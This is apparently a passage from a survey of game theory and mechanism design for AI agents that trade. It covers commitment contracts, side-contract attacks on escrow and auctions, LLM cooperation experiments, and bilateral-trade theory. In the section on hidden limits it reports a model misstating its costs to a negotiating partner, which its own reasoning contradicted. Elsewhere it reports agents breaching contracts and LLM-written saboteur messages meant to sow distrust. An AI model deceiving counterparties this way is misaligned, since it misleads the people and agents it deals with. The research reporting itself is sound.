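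The client still prefers not to pay until the tenth round, so stopping early leaves both with 0. A player also cannot gain by adding a manipulative promise, because 10 is too little to make the provider work unpaid or the client pay for nothing. Refusing to trade therefore remains a credible response. No goods or money move until the promises are large enough, so neither party can leave early with what it has already received, as it could if payment were made in instalments.

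The general theorem covers any finite game with a starting equilibrium that survives small changes in the payoffs. This requirement excludes equilibria in which a player would do just as well by switching to an action it never uses there, since a tiny promise could then destroy the equilibrium. If the cap is low enough, the players can reach any division of the largest total payoff that leaves each of them better off than in the starting equilibrium.

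The theorem doesn't determine which division the players should choose, and each will prefer one that favors itself. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split of the gain, which would give each side 45 in the dataset job. Their construction needs more rounds as the cap shrinks. This may be a small burden for software, but not if each round requires a blockchain transaction with a fee.

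### What a contract cannot distinguish

All these results assume that a contract can depend on every relevant circumstance. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves one out, either because nobody foresaw it or because no outsider could verify it.

Suppose half of all labelling jobs come with noisy raw data, and only the provider can tell which ones. Extra checking adds 50 to the dataset's value if the data is noisy and nothing if it is clean. It costs the provider 20 on noisy data and 10 on clean data. The contract can offer a bonus for checking, but the bonus has to be the same in both cases. If it is at least 20, the provider also checks clean data, which wastes 10 on half the jobs. If it is lower, the provider leaves noisy data unchecked, which loses a net gain of 30 on half the jobs. The best bonus is therefore at least 20, and it still wastes an average of 5 per job.

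Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) give a general account of this loss in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They divide the possible states of the world into cells, each containing states that the contract cannot distinguish. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all its states. They define the cooperation gap as the average difference between the largest possible total and the total in the best equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach. They prove that, under a condition called strict incontractibility, the gap is greater than zero for every mechanism that works within those cells, whatever fines, bonuses or restrictions it uses.

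The theorem's condition is that, under any such mechanism, there is a positive probability of a state in which no efficient combination of actions is an equilibrium. A gap follows almost immediately from this condition, so the theorem's importance depends on how often the condition holds. Huang and colleagues argue that it is common, because many contracts are too costly or technically impossible to enforce in full. They accept that the theorem does not apply when contracts can cover everything, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. If the labelling contract could depend on whether checking had improved the dataset, a bonus of 30 for improvement would remove the loss. The abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* originally stated that "no realistic mechanism" could close the gap, while the conference listing has "no common mechanism", which is easier to defend.

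Their proposed remedy is to build agents that care about others. Such an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times everyone's total payoff. Checking noisy data lowers the provider's payoff by 20 and raises the total by 30, so a provider with λ of at least two thirds checks it without a bonus. It does not check clean data, because that would lower its own payoff and the total, so no contract has to identify the noisy jobs. However, Huang and colleagues warn that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can verify each other's dispositions. Verifying dispositions may be no easier than verifying the work.

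### Commitment as a move in the game

An agent on a blockchain can also bind itself without anybody's consent. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model this with a game tree, a diagram whose branches are possible moves and whose end points give the payoffs. Deploying a smart contract is an extra move that removes some of the owner's later moves. The owner must always keep at least one move, and which moves it removes can't depend on information it won't have when it moves.

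An agent gains by removing its own options when this changes what others do. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which one player chooses whether to hand over a coin, and a second player then chooses whether to trigger nuclear annihilation. Normally the first player keeps the coin, because the second would never carry out a threat that destroys them both. But if the second player deploys a contract that automatically triggers the annihilation unless the second player receives the coin, the first player hands it over.

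With one contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one party commits first and the other responds. In the dataset job, if the provider deploys a contract that accepts only a price of 149, the client gets 1 of the 90 at stake. The client accepts because refusing would give it 0. If the client instead commits first to paying no more than 61, the provider gets 1. Being able to commit first never hurts a party, because it can deploy a contract that binds it to nothing.

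The deal is at risk when neither side sees the other's commitment in time. Suppose each either insists on its extreme price or stays flexible, and two flexible agents settle on 100:

| | Provider flexible | Provider insists on 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Client flexible | client 50, provider 40 | client 1, provider 89 |
| Client insists on 61 | client 89, provider 1 | client 0, provider 0 |

This game has two equilibria in which one side insists and the other gives way, and each side prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, with the client insisting 98% of the time and the provider 97.5%. The deal then collapses in about 96% of cases, and their combined payoff averages about 4 out of a possible 90.

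If both sides can deploy contracts one after the other, the side that goes first can make its contract depend on the other side's. The provider's contract could rule out a deal with any client that has not deployed a contract accepting 149. A client that committed to 61 would then get nothing. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that two contracts produce a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader announces a response to every strategy the follower might choose. The commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues also respond to each other and can support many divisions of the gain, but when contracts are deployed in sequence, the first mover picks the division it likes best.

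Landis and Schwartzbach point out that the first contract only has to check whether the other side has deployed one exact piece of code, not work out what any given program will do. Finding the best contract is harder. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast algorithm for games with two contracts in which every player sees all earlier moves. They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

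The order of commitment that is best for both parties depends on the game. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) considers an informed sender that sends a message to a receiver, which then acts. An efficient equilibrium always exists if the receiver commits to its payments first, but may not exist if the sender commits first. Even when the receiver commits first, some equilibria may be inefficient.

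### Attacks on escrow, auctions and prices

Designers usually analyse a smart contract by considering only the moves its own code offers. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) argues that users can also deploy further contracts, called side contracts, to make their moves for them. A formally verified contract can be safe in isolation and still be open to attack through side contracts. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting players commit, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. A game is trivially resilient if its equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome.

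In one published design for an escrow program, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of a file, and both sides add a deposit as a guarantee of honest behaviour. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the program compares the file with the fingerprint, and a buyer that disputed falsely loses its deposit.

A seller that commits first can turn this rule against the buyer. Its side contract sends a wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the correct one. Suppose the dataset is worth 150 to the buyer, the price is 100 and the deposit is 40. A buyer that complies gets the dataset but loses its deposit, so it ends up with 10 instead of 50. If it refuses, it gets 0. The seller earns no more than in an honest sale, so the attack depends on the seller preferring to harm the buyer when this costs it nothing. Raising the deposit above 50 would stop this version of the attack, but in the full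 design, where the seller can also submit garbage, the attack works with a deposit of any size.

The second design resists the attack. It sends disputes to an outside judge that is right more than half the time, and the seller must either give up or add its own deposit to contest the claim. Forcing the buyer into a false dispute could cost the seller money, because the judge sometimes errs in the buyer's favour. The threat is also too weak to make the buyer comply.

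Auctions fail differently, because the buyers gain together at the seller's expense. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers buyers who know each other's valuations and compete for identical items. Suppose a server has two slots, and three clients value a slot at 60, 80 and 100. Normally the two highest bidders each pay just over 60, leaving them with gains of about 20 and 40 and the seller with about 120.

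The client with the highest valuation now deploys a contract that commits it to bid two tiny units of currency if the other two clients commit to bidding one, and to bid as usual otherwise. If they comply, it gets a slot for almost nothing and the other two each have an even chance of getting the remaining slot. That chance is worth about 30 to the client that would have got nothing and about 40 to the one that would have got 20. Both therefore comply, so the seller earns almost nothing.

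The attack requires valuations to be fairly close, since a bidder that values an item far more than the others do would rather pay than risk losing it. The leader can get around this by promising free items to a few such bidders. When valuations are drawn uniformly from a range and there are many items, the attack almost always works if bidders outnumber items by less than about 53%. It applies to first-price and second-price auctions and to the fee system of the Ethereum blockchain.

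Commitment contracts can also undermine competition between sellers. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) describes a buyer who passes a row of sellers with identical goods and loses some of the value by waiting for the next one. If each wait reduces the value by a tenth of the original, the first seller can normally charge only that tenth. But it can deploy a contract that drops its price to zero unless every other seller commits to charging the full value. The others then earn nothing whether or not they comply, so complying is a best response, and the first seller can charge the buyer the full value. It can also offer its rivals a small bribe so that they prefer to comply.

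### Possible defences

Landis and Schwartzbach give an efficient test that designers can run before deploying a mechanism for two parties who see every move. The test works backwards through the game tree and records, at each point, which outcomes the first party to commit could force by threatening the other with something worse. The mechanism is resilient if, whichever party commits first, the best outcome that party can force for itself is the original equilibrium. Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game that is resilient when several players can commit stays resilient when fewer can. They leave open how to design resilient mechanisms in general.

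For auctions, they suggest adding lotteries, which would give up some of the revenue that the attack threatens. Requiring both parties' consent, as formal contracts do, prevents one side from changing the payoffs alone. But it does not stop a provider from committing to reject every price below 149, so protecting the client's share requires a rule that sets the price before either side can commit.

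The auction and pricing attacks are theoretical results. In 2024, Landis and Schwartzbach judged that the pricing attack was not yet feasible, partly because the instructions most blockchains support are too limited. They published the attack so that developers could prepare before blockchains became more capable.

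## What happened when language models were given mediators and contracts

The theorems about mediators and contracts assume that agents can find an equilibrium and will follow it. Language models may do neither. They can misread a mediator's plan, reject a good contract, or keep cheating when it no longer benefits them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same models the same games under several mechanisms and comparing the results.

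### Six models and four games

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the earlier example with a mediator.
- The public goods game was like the earlier one with three players, but it multiplied the contributions by 1.5 instead of 2. Everyone ended with 1.5 if all contributed and 1 if nobody did.
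- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the cheaper seller got its own price plus 2, and the other got that same price minus 2. Undercutting by one pays until both sellers reach 2.
- In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with a second, who decided whether to share the returns. They got 10 each if both cooperated and 4 each if neither did. A second player that kept everything from a trusting investor got 20 and left the investor with 0.

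The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. They also replaced the actions' names with labels such as A0 and A1, so that a model could not simply repeat what it had read about a famous game. Each model made 8,586 decisions, and together the models made more than 50,000.

Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round. One version showed each agent its partner's recent games, and a fuller version also showed the histories of that partner's earlier partners.

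For both mediation and contracts, each agent first proposed a design and then voted for as many of the proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most votes took effect, with ties broken at random. A mediator's design specified an action for each possible number of delegators, such as "defect if one agent delegates, cooperate if two do". A contract set the amount that a player would receive from the others, or pay to them, for choosing each action. It applied only if everyone signed.

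### What the theory promises

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each approach can support cooperation. Their Theorem 1 covers any game in which some combination of actions would give every player more than a Nash equilibrium does. With mediation or contracts, the players can get these higher payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same is true of repetition and the fuller version of reputation, as long as another round is likely enough.

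The proof for mediation includes the design stage:

1. Every agent proposes the same mediator. It plays the better actions if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the original equilibrium actions for those who did.
2. Every agent votes for this design and no other.
3. If the design wins, everyone delegates. An agent that withdraws alone faces opponents who play the original equilibrium, so it gets less than it would have got by delegating.
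4. If another design wins, everyone ignores it and plays the original equilibrium. No agent can therefore gain by promoting a different mediator.

The contract in the proof makes every other player pay a large sum to each player that does its part. If every player does its part, the payments cancel out. In the dataset job, a payment of 110 produces the same payoffs as a breach penalty of 110.

Theorem 1 does not rule out bad equilibria. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism, because an agent that expects the others to reject the contract and defect gains nothing by signing alone. The theorem is therefore not enough to predict whether language models will cooperate.

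### How much the models cooperated

In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the average when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulated selection of the better-performing models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
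| Reputation, full histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its unit instead of contributing it about 80% of the time.

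Reputation helped least, and longer histories made it less effective. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that agents can act on some mechanisms more easily than others. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate, but an agent has to interpret a history before using it. He adds that the reputation games gave agents no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour, so a better-designed reputation system might do well.

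Contracts beat mediation by 0.11 on average, with nearly all of the difference coming from the public goods game. The two were close in the other three games, and mediation did slightly better in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o and Qwen often failing to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its dominant strategy but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

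The number of players may explain why this did the most damage in the public goods game. If one agent doesn't use the mediator, a well-designed mediator stops cooperating on behalf of the rest. A random pair from the six models includes GPT-4o or Qwen 56% of the time, and a random group of three does so 70% of the time. A good contract is less fragile once everyone has signed it, because it makes contributing worthwhile whatever the others do.

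The average score under contracts doesn't show that some models transferred large amounts to others. The Gemini model that didn't reason scored 1.14, more than it could have earned from full cooperation, because it collected payments from others. Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's score varied widely between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The right to refuse a contract protects an agent only if it can tell which contracts are bad for it.

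### How often the proposals would have worked

Here, a mediator works if delegating to it is a Nash equilibrium and leads everyone to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators met this standard. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's designs tended to fail in both of these games, while Qwen's tended to fail in the traveller's dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game.

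Proposed contracts often met a higher standard, making cooperation weakly dominant. They did so 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma, where Qwen's contracts achieved only a Nash equilibrium. In the trust game, Claude's contracts succeeded 83% of the time and those of the other models between 50% and 67%. This may be partly because a contract in the trust game has to make sharing at least 10 points more attractive to the second player, while one in the prisoner's dilemma needs to shift the payoffs by only 1 point.

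A group needs only one good proposal, as long as its members recognise it. At least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time, except for mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. After a contract won, agents signed it at even higher rates.

### Selection of the better models

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users moved to the models that earned more. Each model starts with a sixth of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, they compute every model's average payoff against the current mix, multiply its share by *e* to the power of 0.1 times that payoff, and rescale the shares to add up to one. If one model earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of their shares doubles about every seven steps, and the weaker model has practically disappeared after 100 steps.

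Without a mechanism, this removes GPT-4o, and the average falls from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes models that fail to cooperate when cooperating would benefit them, and the average rises to about 1. Repetition needs no third party, but the same agents must keep meeting.

The calculation uses payoffs from match-ups between the same six models, and none of them learns, so no new way of cheating can appear. The score of 1.00 for mediation comes from a population that no longer includes the models that could not use a mediator. A real market might keep them, since clients also care about price and Qwen was the cheapest model in the test.

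The ranking of contracts above mediation is tentative. The researchers repeated each match-up only three times, and the reported uncertainties (±0.04 for contracts and ±0.08 for mediation) are nearly as large as the gap between the two mechanisms. Developers have since released models stronger than all six tested. Tewolde also cautions that the experiment compares particular designs, not mediation and contracts in general. In each game, the software had an exact record of what every player had done, so nobody had to judge whether a dataset was good.

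### A market with hostile agents

Ng and Shen built a market in which 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, could talk, choose partners and trade repeatedly. Each agent could make one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 for every unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one of each of the other goods therefore earned 4. A fifth of any unused stock spoiled each round.

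Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and hand over nothing. All agents could send private and public messages, and each saw a record of how its past partners had behaved.

The market ran for 200 rounds. Four hostile agents that always cheated joined in round 51, four more in round 101 and another eight in round 151, bringing the total to 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows the average honest agent's gains for each 50 rounds. Rounding causes small differences in the totals.

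| Condition | What it added to messages | 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A mediator carries out trades that both sides delegate | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputation scores and can change neighbours | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A regulator warns, fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
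| Messages only | Nothing | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A party in breach pays the victim 6 | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees each agent's score | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Victims pay 1 to bring a case to an adjudicator | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | An agent can spend 1 to cost another 3 | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

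Mediation gave honest agents 29% larger gains than messages alone, and its advantage grew as hostile agents arrived. It was the only condition in which gains rose at every stage. The agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades. But gains were more equal under the regulator, with a Gini coefficient of 0.07, compared with 0.22 under mediation (0 means everyone gains the same amount).

The market with only messages did surprisingly well, given that almost every model in *CoopEval* defected without a mechanism. But the agents in this market met the same neighbours for 200 rounds and remembered who had cheated, so they already had the benefits of repetition. The experiment therefore measures what each mechanism adds to repeated dealing, and four of the seven mechanisms made honest agents worse off.

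Contracts were one of those four, even in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile agent had arrived. Traders completed 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 using only messages. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire. 3,330 came due, and in 708 of those one party breached. Ng and Shen blame the number of steps needed to agree a contract and the agents' fear of the penalty. The penalty's size may also have mattered, because it stayed at 6 however large the trade was. Each unit was worth 3 to the agent that consumed it, so an agent could gain by breaching a contract for three or more units.

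The instructions probably favoured mediation. They told agents that delegation was their "strongest tool against defection" and advised them to delegate when a partner had cheated before. The instructions for the design stage included an example of a sensible mediator, which carried out the trade if both sides delegated and cancelled it if only one did. In *CoopEval*, the agents had to work out a plan for themselves.

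### Attacks on the mediated market

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple hostile agents with saboteurs whose messages DeepSeek-V3 wrote. The saboteurs still cheated automatically in every trade. The researchers wrote six versions of the saboteurs' instructions, using each version's failures to improve the next.

The first version backfired, and honest agents gained 14% more than they had with the simple cheats. The next four reduced their gains by 2.4% to 6.7%. The sixth cut them the most, by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. Its saboteurs cited a real trade from the public record and added a claim about motives that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. They sent 1,099 such messages, along with 766 trade offers meant to waste honest agents' time and goods.

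The sixth attack made honest agents suspicious of each other, and trades between them fell by 28.5% in rounds 51 to 100. It didn't have to defeat the mediator, because a mediator can protect a trade only after two agents have decided to make it.

Ng and Shen conclude that saboteurs could distort the mediated market but not make it fail, since honest agents still made gains. However, they ran each version of the attack only once. The 14% rise under the first version is as large as the loss under the sixth, so chance could account for much of either. They also ran the attacks only against mediation, although their own definition of robustness requires a comparison with an unmediated market under the same attack.

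The saboteurs also had no way to attack the mediator. In the sixth version, their instructions were to vote for a mediator that would force trades through instead of cancelling them, but the honest agents had already chosen one in round 1, and the saboteurs did not arrive until round 51. The simulation ran the mediator, which charged nothing, always had correct information about what each side had delivered, and could not take a bribe.

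### Later tests with other contracts

Later experiments support the finding that enforcement helps, but also show that much depends on the form of the contract. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* describes a game in which two copies of the same model cross a board and pay a coloured chip for each square. Each starts with none of the other's colour, so they may have to help each other. Without a contract, agents broke 32% of their promises to pay for a partner's move. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

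When agents negotiated terms that software then carried out, their joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. They did worse with contracts in ordinary language, for which another model read the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but agents with an ordinary-language contract made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, and often gave the contract as their reason for declining.

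On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised that player's reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Most models played each board only once under each type of contract, so these results are also preliminary.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven newer models in simulated financial crises. In one, 15 depositors chose whether to leave their money in a bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma because a depositor has good reason to stay if it expects the others to. Even so, the bank failed in 77% of runs when depositors could not make commitments.

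The researchers then let depositors make promises that the software enforced. The bank failed in 46% of runs when it paid depositors to stay, 29% when it asked for unpaid promises and 26% when depositors formed their own coalition. Payments helped less partly because the bank had to count them as debts, so it offered few. Paid contracts therefore do not always work best, although they did in *CoopEval*. The results also depended heavily on the model. With one of the two GPT models, the bank survived at most one run in five under any arrangement.

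Agents may also break contracts that nobody enforces. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language-model agents negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple program that made gradual concessions. The agents left out useful conditions and broke their agreements when it suited them. Instructions forbidding breaches made breaches less common but often substantially reduced the agents' payoffs.

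A contract can fail without a breach if the parties are free to renegotiate it. Suppose the provider has spent 60 on a dataset that nobody else wants. The client can offer 10 instead of the agreed 100, and the provider is better off accepting that than getting nothing. Economists call this hold-up, and a provider that expects it may not start the work. In an earlier experiment, an option contract led people to invest more even though they could renegotiate it. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests this contract between two language-model agents and reports that it did not protect the investment.

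## Mediators that propose the terms when each side has private information

Most of the results so far assume that the two agents know each other's payoffs. In a real job, only the client knows that the dataset is worth 150 to it, and only the provider knows that its cost is 60.

### Why agents hide their limits

A provider that knew the client would pay up to 150 could ask for 149, and a client that knew the provider's cost could offer 61. So each does better by claiming a tighter limit than it has, and language models do this without being told to lie. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues recorded, GPT-5.1 was trying to buy an item from Claude Sonnet 5. The item was worth 26.6 to GPT-5.1 and cost Claude 22.4. GPT-5.1 offered 25. Claude replied that this was below its cost, although in its private reasoning for the same turn it calculated a profit of 2.6. GPT-5.1 took the reply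 as evidence of a higher cost and raised its offer only to 26. Claude refused, and they made no deal.

A mediator that hears both sides' limits in confidence can also report that no deal is possible while keeping the size of the gap between those limits secret.

Even when reports are confidential, either side can still gain by misreporting. Suppose the mediator sets the price halfway between the two reports. If the client honestly reports 150 and the provider honestly reports 60, the price is 105. If the client reports 110 instead, the price falls to 85 and the client saves 20. But if it reports less than 60, it loses the deal. The client doesn't know the provider's report, so it has to weigh a better price against the risk of no deal. The provider faces the same tradeoff.

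### The revelation principle

A cleverer procedure might do better, perhaps with several rounds of offers, a deadline or a long conversation. Theorists don't have to examine these one by one, because of a result called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is a mechanism with the same outcomes in which both sides report their limits to a mediator and honest reporting is an equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, outline how to build it:

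1. Each side reports its limit in confidence.
2. The mediator works out what agents with those limits would have done in the original game.
3. It carries out the result, including the price.

If an agent could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had a different limit, so the original strategies would not have been in equilibrium. Therefore, no form of negotiation can achieve an outcome in equilibrium that honest reporting to a mediator cannot.

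The assumption that traders play equilibrium strategies matters for language models. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, Crawford (2015) replaces equilibrium with a model in which traders reason only a limited number of steps about each other, and finds that the revelation principle fails.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item, which here is the dataset job. It makes these assumptions:

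- The client's value and the provider's cost are independent, and each can fall anywhere within some range.
- The two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
- Each agent knows its own limit but only the probabilities of the other's.
- Both agents are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about their average gain in money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism meets all four conditions a designer would like. The first is that honest reporting is an equilibrium. The second is that each agent, once it knows its own limit, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. The third is that nobody outside the deal has to add money. The fourth is that the job goes ahead exactly when its value exceeds its cost.

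The reason is easiest to see when the value and the cost are both equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let 1 stand for 200, so that the dataset's value of 150 is 0.75 and the cost of 60 is 0.3. The value exceeds the cost half the time, by a third on average, so an efficient mechanism produces an average gain of 1/6. It would have to pay out more than that to keep both sides honest:

1. A client with value *v* could report a slightly lower value. It would then get the same terms as an honest client with that lower value, but each deal would be worth a little more to it. To prevent this, the mechanism must let a client's expected gain rise with its value, at a rate equal to its chance of a deal.
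2. If every worthwhile job goes ahead, that chance is *v*, because the cost is below *v* with probability *v*. A client with value *v* must therefore expect to gain at least *v*²/2. Over all possible clients, this averages 1/6.
3. By the same argument, the provider must also expect 1/6 on average.
4. Together they need 1/3, but the jobs produce only 1/6.

The theorem depends on its assumptions. If the client's value were always at least 100 and the provider's cost never more than 100, a price of 100 would always work. The theorem also requires that each side's limit can fall anywhere in its range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose cost is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade and no others.

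### Sealed offers

Since full efficiency is impossible, the mediator needs the best feasible mechanism, which the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). Each side submits one sealed offer. If the client's bid is at least as high as the provider's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two.

In an equilibrium of the uniform case, the provider asks for two thirds of its cost plus 1/4, and the client bids two thirds of its value plus 1/12. In the dataset job, the provider asks for 90 and the client bids about 117, so they trade at about 103 even though both have misstated their limits. But if the client valued the dataset at only 100, it would bid about 83, which is below the provider's 90. They would not trade, and would lose a joint gain of 40.

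In general, the job goes ahead only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4, or 50 in the dataset job. The average gain is 9/64, which is 84% of the maximum. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism meeting their first three conditions gives a higher average gain in this case.

### Posted prices

To play that equilibrium, each agent must know the range of the other's possible limits and expect the other to misstate its limit by the amount the equilibrium prescribes. A posted price avoids this. The mediator announces a price before either side reports anything, and the job goes ahead if both accept. Neither agent can influence the price, so each has a dominant strategy of accepting any price within its limit.

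The best posted price in the uniform case is 1/2, or 100 in the dataset job. Both sides accept it a quarter of the time, and the average gain from those deals is 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8.

| Mechanism | The job goes ahead if | Chance of a deal | Average gain | In the dataset job | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency (not feasible) | value exceeds cost | 50% | 1/6 | 33.3 | 100% |
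| Sealed offers | value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 | 28.1 | 84% |
| Posted price of 1/2 | cost is below 1/2 and value above it | 25% | 1/8 | 25.0 | 75% |

Of the two feasible mechanisms, sealed offers lose deals with small gains, while a posted price can also lose deals with large ones. For example, a client with a value of 90 refuses to pay a posted price of 100 even if the provider's cost is only 20, though sealed offers would have produced a deal at 70.

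Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms that give both traders a dominant strategy. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, note that this result also requires that neither trader end up worse off than without a deal and that the buyer pay exactly what the seller receives. They describe a mechanism that drops the payment condition and produces larger average gains than any posted price. Crawford's result gives another reason to prefer posted prices for agents that may not reason their way to an equilibrium. If a mediator cannot observe how many steps ahead the traders reason, only posted prices, possibly drawn at random, ensure that they report their private information truthfully.

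A mediator still has to choose the price. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) proves that when the buyer's and the seller's limits come from the same distribution, the best fixed price is that distribution's mean, which secures at least half of the possible gains from trade. The mediator needs only an average, which a platform could estimate from past jobs. But the assumption of a shared distribution fits stock traders, who may buy one day and sell the next, better than it fits clients and providers. A dataset usually costs the provider much less to make than it is worth to the client, and the paper extends the guarantee only to some cases where the distributions differ.

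### Subsidies, fees and a mediator that wants a profit

A mediator willing to lose money can achieve full efficiency. It charges the client the provider's reported cost and pays the provider the client's reported value. An agent's report doesn't affect the price it pays or receives, so honesty is a dominant strategy. In the dataset job, the client pays 60, the provider receives 150, and the mediator loses 90.

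The average loss is 1/6, or 33.3 per job, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough. This is a poor bargain for whoever pays it, because the subsidy raises the total gain by only 5.2 per job compared with sealed offers. The rest goes from the mediator to the two agents.

The mediator could recover its loss through fees if the agents signed up before they knew their limits. Each expects to gain 33.3 per job from the scheme, so a fee of 16.7 from each would cover the loss and leave both better off on average. But a client that later valued the dataset at only 20 would expect to gain about 1 and owe 16.7, so it would want to withdraw. Fees work only if the agents commit in advance to paying them, for example by subscribing to a platform for many jobs.

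Competition also reduces the problem. The theorem covers one client and one provider, but *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. A client that wants ordinary labelling work can choose among many providers, so it loses less to hidden limits than a client that needs a dataset only one provider can make.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out what a profit-seeking broker would do if the agents could trade only through it. In the uniform case, it charges the client the provider's cost plus 1/2, pays the provider the client's value minus 1/2, and keeps the difference. The agents trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/2, or 100 in the dataset job, so a client with a value of 150 and a provider with a cost of 60 would not trade. The total gain falls to half of the maximum, and the broker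 takes half of that.

### Proposing terms and imposing them

A mediator can only recommend a decision, while an arbitrator can impose one. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares both with direct talks in a model where one party has information and the other has to act on it. An arbitrator can always do at least as well as a mediator, because it could impose whatever the mediator would have recommended. A mediator can likewise do at least as well as direct talks, because it could pass on every message unchanged. These arguments don't establish how much arbitration improves on mediation, or mediation on direct talks.

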